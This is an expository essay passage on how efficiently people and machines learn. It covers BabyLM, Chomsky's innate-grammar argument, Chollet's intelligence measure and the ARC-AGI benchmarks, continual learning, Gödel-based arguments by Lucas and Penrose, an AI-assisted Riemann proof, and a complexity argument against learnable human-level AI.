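Researchers who enter the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* compares these amounts with what a child hears by the age of 13. On Frank's figures, hearing 100 million words would take about eight years in a talkative home and 83 years in a quiet one. The organisers also had practical reasons for the limit, since small models are cheap enough for many more teams to try new ideas (Wilcox et al., 2025).

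One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *BabyLLM Challenge Findings* reports that the 2023 winner, LTG BERT, beat Meta's Llama 2 on three of four evaluations, although Llama 2 had trained on about two trillion tokens, some 20,000 times as much text. LTG BERT learned by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner of the smaller track in 2025 used the same approach and also changed which words it hid as training went on.

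The fourth contest, in 2026, has a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). Besides grammar, the contest tests everyday knowledge and keeping track of things in a text, and it measures whether models learn words in roughly the order that children do (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026). A separate contest for Chinese attracted 18 teams to its final stage, and different systems won its tracks for language understanding and for modelling human cognition (*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, 2026). A model that handles language well from little text may therefore still learn it quite differently from a child.

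The small models are much worse at using language than at judging it. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that even the best early entries could not produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes an attempt to give GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, something like a child's limits, but the result did not sound like a child. Frank adds that a child can learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas models trained on as much text as a person encounters cannot pick up a new task from examples.

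### Chomsky's argument for innate grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to learn grammar from experience alone. In his best-known example, an English speaker turns "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence. But this rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" in the main clause, so it depends on how the sentence is built rather than on word order.

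Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus:

1. The simple questions that children hear fit both rules.
2. Children hardly ever hear the longer questions that would show which rule is right.
3. They nevertheless all learn the correct one.
4. Therefore, something in children's minds must favour that rule before they hear any English.

The evidence for the second and third steps is fairly good. Julie Legate and Charles Yang reported in 2002 that only 14 of the 20,651 questions in recordings of adults speaking to one child would have helped, or about one in 1,500. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask the longer kind of question. The children made other mistakes but never moved the wrong "is".

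The argument shows that children have a helpful preference for some rules over others, but doesn't show that this preference is specifically about grammar. Every learner needs some such preference, because any finite set of examples fits countless rules. For example, a child may treat the words "that is barking" as a unit because the child understands that they describe the dog.

Experiments with small networks give mixed results. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of speech to children, and the networks generalised more in line with the incorrect rule. The same year, Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that networks could learn to prefer the correct kind of rule from ordinary text. Training on simple language, such as speech to children, produced this preference with about a tenth as much data as training on Wikipedia. The outcome evidently depends on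 details of the training, so neither experiment settles what a child needs.

Larger models have mastered English questions, and some researchers concluded that these models refute Chomsky. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the central mystery is how children become fluent after so little exposure, and that people need several orders of magnitude less data than these models. This defends Chomsky's question well, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at English, for which developers have trillions of words. The models' need for data is a more serious problem for the thousands of languages with little written text.

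### Impossible languages

Chomsky and two co-authors made a related complaint in 2023. They argued that language models learn languages no human community could speak, and learn them as easily as real ones, so the models cannot tell us anything about human language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered the BabyLM text to create impossible languages. In one, they scrambled the words of each sentence, and in another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb. Networks with GPT-2's design learned normal English more easily than the altered versions.

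Imry Ziv and colleagues used the same method in 2025 with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the impossible version of a language as easily as the real one. Kallini's result may therefore reflect the particular alterations she chose, and networks seem to lack at least some of the biases that people have. Being able to learn impossible languages does no harm in itself, so this matters to an engineer only if the missing biases would have reduced the amount of text a machine needs.

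### Do evolution and the senses supply the missing data?

Frank suggests three reasons why children learn so efficiently: evolution prepared their brains, they learn through several senses at once, and other people talk with them and adjust what they say. If any of these is right, a word count leaves out much of what helps a child learn.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has popularised a calculation comparing the data a child receives through the eyes with the text used to train a language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes per second, the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A model trained on ten trillion tokens, at around four bytes each, has received 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. By this count, the child has received about three times as much data as the model.

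However, most of those bytes are repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Also, children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk with at most a modest delay. Sight therefore cannot be what makes up for the missing trillions of words, at least for grammar.

The senses probably help more with the meanings of words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, together with transcripts of what people said. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours. Such studies matter because, as *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* observes, it is unclear what a machine trained on trillions of words can show about a child who hears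 only millions.

Evolution's contribution is harder to assess. Children cannot inherit English, and the human genome is much too small to hold anything like a language model's training data. But a small amount of the right inherited information can replace a large amount of experience. For example, a single bit is enough to choose between the two rules for questions, and a child without that bit would have to wait for one of the rare sentences that show which rule is correct.

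If evolution did supply such biases, human sample efficiency is partly the result of an earlier, extremely inefficient search. Developers can do something similar by training a model once, at great expense, and then copying it as often as they like. The training would correspond to both evolution and childhood, so the fair comparison with an adult would be how quickly the trained model learns something new.

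### What would have to be counted

The gap in sample efficiency between people and language models depends on the skill, which experience is counted and what each learner had at the start, so a comparison has to specify all three. Qwen3 trained on 600,000 times as many words as a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard. But a good entry in the BabyLM challenge can learn to judge whether sentences are grammatical from 100 million words, less than twice as many as that child has heard.

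Counting repetition changes the figure again. As *The Limitations of Large Language Models* points out, the early BabyLM rules limited the size of the text but not how many times a model could train on it. The rules now allow ten passes, for a total of up to a billion words, about 17 times what the five-year-old has heard. Children may also replay their experiences in memory or in sleep, and nobody knows how to count that.

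Frank warns that the tests often differ too. Researchers usually give language models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with a lot of help. So no single ratio can describe how much better people are at learning. Someone who argues that general AI is hard to build because machines need too much data should say which skill they mean and show that enough data for it does not exist.

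### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet tried to build this kind of accounting into the definition of intelligence itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. A prior is any knowledge or bias that the learner has before the experience being counted. Without the weights he attaches to different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly:

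intelligence = average over tasks of *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)

All three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that could do the task to the required standard:

- *P*, for priors, is the share of that program that the learner's starting state already supplies.
- *E*, for experience, is the share that the learner takes in from relevant experience.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the share that would still be missing from the shortest program that handles all the practice examples correctly.

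Suppose the shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and the best program for the practice examples would leave 400 of them unknown, so that *GD* is 0.4. A learner that starts with 100 relevant bits and gains 300 more from experience scores 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. A learner that starts with the same 100 bits but needs 700 bits of experience scores 0.5. If a programmer writes 900 bits of the solution into a machine and it learns the other 100, it scores 0.4, however well it performs. Chess programs likewise get little credit because their programmers supply much of the solution.

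Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet used the definition mainly to guide test design. If every test-taker needs only the same basic priors and sees the same few examples, differences in their scores should mostly reflect how well they learn.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, for example that objects persist and shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless.

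*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes the early results. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. In 2020 the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger hardly helped, with scores rising only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024).

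OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of them at 20 cents per puzzle.

High scores on these two versions may not show efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number codes for colours although the prompt had not explained them, so the model must have encountered ARC puzzles in training. Developers can also train models on millions of similar generated puzzles, which makes the hidden ones much less novel. In Chollet's terms, such a model has large priors that the test does not measure.

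Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers removed. The run took an hour and a half on a single graphics card, and the model solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Current methods can learn a surprising amount from little data, although people solve the same puzzles without seeing a thousand others first.

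### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but gets no instructions and is not told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. To check that two games were really different, the designers tested whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran up to a million random moves to make sure nobody could win by luck after the first level.

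ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. A player scores 100% by completing every level with no more actions than the human baseline, which is the median for people who completed that level. Thinking between moves doesn't count, so the score measures experience (*E* in Chollet's formula), not computation or prior knowledge.

About 500 members of the public tested the games, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants in the controlled study. At least two people beat each game on their first attempt, which is the basis for the claim that the games are "100% solvable by humans". That claim does not mean that a typical person scores 100%. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

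| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Part of the gap came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew too long, deleted its oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move, using only its past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning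 and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below the average tester's.

According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. Specialised software scored even higher. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened and then use it to plan. This reached about 99% on the public games without changing the models. But the researchers devised the method, so the score reflects their ingenuity as well as the models' ability.

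GPT-6 Astra needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model's September results on games that are not public. One run with OpenAI's memory features scored 98.6%. In that run, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of each game in a compact algebraic shorthand it had devised.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person. This contradicted the organisers' prediction before the launch that action efficiency would remain a dividing line between people and AI. They had reasoned that a machine might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person, which is still true of programs that search by brute force.

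The score with OpenAI's memory features is better for comparing the model with people, because human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize still reports the standard score too, because the standard setup gives every company's model the same conditions and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under them. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores were well above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester on the public games.

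ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI. The games are small, their rules never change and their outcomes do not depend on chance, whereas real problems are often open-ended. The run that scored 99.9% also cost $18,817, or at least $170 per game, since at most 110 of the 135 games are not public. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The action counts exclude GPT-6 Astra's training, which used vastly more text than any tester had read. They show that a trained model can learn a new game from little experience, which is the fair comparison with humans if training corresponds to evolution and childhood.

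### The December 2026 prizes

Entrants to the annual ARC Prize contest must run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use the largest models. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced that four teams had passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls this the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

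Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Faisal also mentions a model trained from scratch with only 76 million adjustable settings, which scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Large language models are thousands of times bigger. The organisers plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can invent new ideas, which suggests that they no longer see learning the rules of a small, tidy world as the main gap.

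### Learning that lasts

All these successes involve learning within a single task. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which a model tests guesses about a game and saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code to files. The entry scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The model's weights do not change while it plays, so deleting the files would erase what it had learned about the game.

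A person who works somewhere for six months gets better at the job and keeps most of the improvement. Researchers call this continual learning. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025 because it lacked this ability. The obvious way to give it to a neural network is to keep training the network on new experience, but new training tends to overwrite what the network has already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add one to single digits and then to add two, and it forgot the first set of sums as it learned the second.

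The brain seems to limit how much new learning overwrites old knowledge partly by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and passing them gradually to the cortex. Developers address the same problem in models by mixing old examples with new ones during retraining, or by leaving a model's parameters unchanged and having it keep notes. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses the same scale to compare note-keeping with further training.

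Their test uses 25 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, each of which appears eight times with the same rule but a new grid. Between bursts of practice, a puzzle disappears for about 30 rounds. Each time a puzzle appears, the learner can give up one point to see a worked example. It loses one point for each wrong answer and 16 if it fails altogether. After 200 rounds, the researchers stop all learning and give two final tests, one with new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles and one with 100 puzzles the learner has never seen. They compare the points it loses with those lost by the same system without memory. If the system loses an average of eight points per puzzle without memory and six with it, memory has reduced the loss by 25%.

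| Model | What it keeps between puzzles | Saving on familiar puzzles | Saving on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Worked examples, replayed automatically | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes, with instructions to save a program for each puzzle | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Worked examples, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Programs, saved and rerun automatically | 65% | 3% |
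| Qwen3.5-9B | Changed settings, after training to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% | 29% |

When GLM-5.3 Flash chose what to write down, it saved less than it would have by keeping the old examples. Expert instructions made its notes far more useful for familiar puzzles, but no kind of note clearly helped with new ones, where savings as small as 7% could be due to chance. The notes recorded solutions but did not make the model better at solving puzzles. Changing the model's settings did, and the improvement was larger when the model learned from several users at once, because it saw a greater variety of puzzles.

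Qwen3.5-9B achieved that success by imitating a teacher, a stronger model with expert guidance that Qwen could not see. Lenton and colleagues also tried methods that relied less on a teacher, including rewarding Qwen for its own successes, but these failed. The strongest model in the world has no stronger model to imitate, although it might learn from human experts in the same way. Both models in the table are also small and cheap, and the best models of late 2026 may take better notes.

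Good notes may be an adequate substitute for lasting memory in jobs where the same problems recur. For example, a human worker would also write down the procedure for closing the monthly accounts. Notes are a poor substitute in jobs such as medicine and teaching, where experience improves judgement about cases that nobody has seen before. Developers partly make up for this by releasing new models every few months, each of which can train on records of how people used the last. A new model may improve at medicine in general, but it will not have learned how a particular hospital works unless that hospital's records are in the training data.

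Continual-ARC has only 200 rounds, so it cannot show what would happen over months of work. Still, the engineering premise is more plausible for lasting learning than for learning within a task. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months once models could remember their reasoning for the length of a game. But Lenton and colleagues found no method by which a model became better at solving new puzzles from its own experience alone.

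## Arguments that human thinking cannot be computed or learned by machine

Lenton and colleagues found no way for a model to improve at new problems from its own experience alone, but someone else may find one. Some critics go further and argue that mathematics rules out a machine that could do everything people do, or any practical way of building one. If they are right, the engineering premise is true of every possible method, and past progress in AI is not evidence against it.

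### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument of this kind relies on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result about formal systems. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving statements from them, all exact enough that a computer could check any proof. Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any formal system S that includes basic arithmetic, he could then construct a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement".

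1. Suppose S proves G. S can also verify that this proof exists, which is the opposite of what G says, so S contradicts itself.
2. If S is consistent, meaning that it never contradicts itself, it therefore cannot prove G.
3. That is what G says, so G is true.

Every consistent system of this kind thus cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. S can carry out the reasoning above and prove that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if S is consistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

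### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) used Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting points, so there is a formal system that proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce. The machine cannot produce this system's Gödel sentence, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.

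An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom. Lucas replied that this creates a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically has one it cannot prove, because some finite rule must specify what it adds.

Lucas accepted that machines might imitate any particular piece of human behaviour and surpass people at most things. He also allowed that engineers might one day build something complex enough to have a mind of its own, although he would no longer have called it a machine. The computer scientist Alan Turing had remarked that people make mistakes too, and that nobody could outdo all machines at once. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. General AI only has to perform as well as people, and hardly any task requires people to recognise their own Gödel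 sentences. So even if Lucas's argument is sound, it gives little support to the necessity premise.

### Knowing one's own consistency

The usual objection to Lucas is that the Gödel sentence G of a system S is sure to be true only if S is consistent. Anyone can prove that if S is consistent, then G is true, but so can S. To outdo the machine, a person must also know that the machine is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared. If people are consistent formal systems, Gödel's second theorem implies that they cannot prove their own consistency.

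Mathematicians have sometimes trusted an inconsistent system. In the 1890s the logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on principles that seemed obvious, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Anyone who had applied Lucas's reasoning to Frege's system would have wrongly concluded that it could not prove its Gödel sentence. The system could prove it, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

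Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent system would produce any statement at all. He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think. But assuming this doesn't mean they know it, and engineers could build the same assumption into a machine and let it withdraw its mistakes.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that nobody can construct a system's Gödel sentence without understanding the system thoroughly. If the mind is a formal system, it may be too complicated for anyone to understand that well. C. H. Whiteley had pointed out in 1962 that people face similar limits, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that hardly shows that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

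### Penrose's arguments

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but considers it harmless to AI, because the brain might follow a sound procedure that nobody could know to be sound. Penrose thought we could check such a procedure's axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain would not consist of recognisable axioms and rules. A logician could convert it into that form, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program.

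Penrose's second argument does not require anyone to examine the procedure. Chalmers summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which consists of F and the further assumption "I am F".
3. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
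5. On the assumption that I am F, my powers are the same as those of F′. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

Chalmers blames the contradiction on the claim "I know that I am sound". Any thinker who is certain of having no false beliefs runs into trouble with the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". Believing the sentence would make it false, so the thinker concludes "I do not believe it". But that conclusion means the same as the sentence, so the thinker now believes the sentence and has a false belief. This contradiction arises whether or not the thinker is a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but cannot be certain of it.

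In his reply, Penrose (1996) restricted the thinker to asserting that particular computations never stop, such as a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Chalmers's sentence is not an assertion of this kind, so the restriction removes his contradiction and answers his objection as he stated it. Penrose can still use Gödel sentences, which are of this kind. However, his mathematician still has to reason from the premise "I am F" and trust the results, and that premise is not about a computation that never stops. It is therefore unclear whether Penrose's conclusion still follows under the restriction.

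Penrose also considered it implausible that people follow a sound procedure too complicated for them to recognise as sound. He argued that evolution could hardly have produced such a procedure, since our ancestors had no use for advanced mathematics. He thought natural selection had instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he believed no computer could have. But selection for one ability can produce others in computers too. Developers trained language models mainly to predict text, and the models also learned a good deal of mathematics.

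Mathematicians make errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map convinced his colleagues for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Penrose replied that people can correct such errors, and that he was concerned with what mathematicians could establish in principle. This protects the argument but makes it less relevant to general AI, which has to match real mathematicians, not ideal ones.

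*Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) identifies several technical errors in Penrose's book, though its author, the logician Solomon Feferman, thought that correcting them would leave Penrose's case unchanged. Feferman was convinced that the mind is not a computer, but Penrose's argument did not strengthen that conviction. He also noted that Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable. Gödel's theorem does not show which of these is true.

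### Insight and creativity

Feferman doubted that mathematical thinking is mechanical because of how mathematicians find proofs. In principle, a machine could find a proof by listing every possible proof until one ended with the right statement. Mathematicians instead rely on experience, rules of thumb and insight, and Feferman thought machines could not have the understanding this involves.

The necessity premise is much easier to defend for insight than for recognising Gödel sentences, because scientists, engineers and managers all sometimes need a new way of looking at a problem. Roitblat's *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* describes puzzles that test for insight. In one, a drawer contains black and brown socks in a ratio of five to four, and you must say how many to take out to be sure of a matching pair. The answer is three whatever the ratio, because there are only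 two colours, but many people try to calculate it from the ratio.

The psychologist Norman Maier studied another puzzle in 1931. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for one person to hold both at once, and the task is to tie them together. One solution is to tie a screwdriver to one string and swing it like a pendulum. The solver has to stop thinking of the screwdriver as something that turns screws.

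Roitblat argues that a step-by-step procedure generally cannot solve problems that require insight, or can do so only very tediously. He points out that most machine learning depends on measuring progress toward a goal, but people who need an insight often cannot tell whether they are making progress. He expected computers to lag behind people in creativity for some time.

But "step-by-step procedure" can mean either a recipe for having an insight or the long series of simple calculations that a neural network performs. The network might produce an insight through those calculations even if no recipe for one exists. It also needs a measure of progress only during training, not for every problem it solves afterwards.

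Familiar puzzles are a poor test of whether language models have this ability, because the answers are in the models' training data. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a better test.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A formula gives a close estimate of how many primes lie below any large number, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of that number. For one trillion, the estimate is off by about 38,000, and the square root of one trillion is one million.

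On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. He published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035, according to a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

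Alpöge contributed a great deal. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes at length from the announcement, in which he explains that he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He set the direction, which was to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the analogous situation for the Riemann hypothesis. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

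Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, emphasises that the collaboration took months and thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone. He is right that the result does not show that general AI has arrived, since choosing which ideas to pursue is a large part of research. But if a human colleague had taken the problem from Alpöge's starting point to a complete proof, we would credit the colleague with deep ideas.

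The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had confirmed:

- The library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted, is correct.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
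- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs by different developers.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Understanding the proof is taking much longer. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft of an explanation for human readers that still left thirteen steps unproved. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Even so, Claude must have had some way of judging which steps were promising, because a blind search through possible proofs could never have reached one this long, and this judgment played the role that Feferman attributed to insight.

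The proof therefore refutes the claim that machines cannot contribute deep mathematical ideas, but it does not refute the Gödel argument. Lean's axioms and rules are a formal system, and Gödel showed only that any such system has some truths it cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in Lean. Lucas had also allowed that a machine might match any particular human achievement.

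The certification even illustrates how hard it is to prove one's own consistency. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they never accept a false proof, but that proof assumes standard set theory, as human mathematicians do.

Some of Penrose's broader expectations have proved less accurate. In 1996 he did not believe that a computer could converse as easily and intelligently as the fictional robot in his book, and he thought sensitive questioning would usually expose a machine that lacked understanding. Language models now routinely hold such conversations. They may still lack understanding in Penrose's sense, but that is a claim about their inner nature rather than their ability to converse.

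### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues set out to prove that a machine that matches people could be possible in principle and still be impossible to train. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and can use any possible learning method. The engineer's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to use examples of what people did in various situations to find a program of limited length that behaves suitably in new ones.

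The program does not have to be very good. It only has to satisfy

probability of suitable behaviour ≥ (number of suitable behaviours ÷ number of possible behaviours) + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the size of the description of the situation, and *ε*(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d*. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are suitable, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program must do slightly better. The engineer's method also needs to succeed only some of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that meeting even these requirements is intractable, meaning that the computing time needed becomes impractically long as situations become more complex.

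The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also solve another problem known to be hard.

1. The other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples of strings of bits, each with the label 0 or 1, and a guarantee. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
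2. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this task is NP-hard. A fast solution would provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which most experts believe there are none.
3. Suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and apply the method. If it found a program that predicted new labels better than chance, the first case would be true. If it kept failing, the second would be.
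4. Perfect-vs-Chance would then have a fast solution. If it has none, neither does AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable and that existing AI systems are at best "decoys". In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*, Olivia Guest adds that engineers would run out of natural resources long before they got close.

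Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its inputs like a cipher. Human behaviour is much more orderly. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learner that uses this order could do well on human behaviour even if it fails on ciphers.

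Guerzhoy points out that replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of the ImageNet photographs would not change the mathematics. The proof would then show that no machine could feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks have done so successfully since 2012. It would even show that a machine could not learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) supports this objection, concluding from the "no free lunch" theorem that any claim about general learning assumes that the tasks have some structure. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, but repairing the original proof would require describing human behaviour mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn even for a machine with helpful biases.

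Without such a repair, the proof would seem to rule out human learning too. Children learn how to behave partly by watching what other people do in various situations. Van Rooij and colleagues regard cognition as a form of computation, so they cannot argue that children succeed because brains do something no computer could. If they reply that evolution gave children biases that make the problem manageable, they concede that a learner with the right biases can succeed, and the proof does not show that engineers could not supply those biases.

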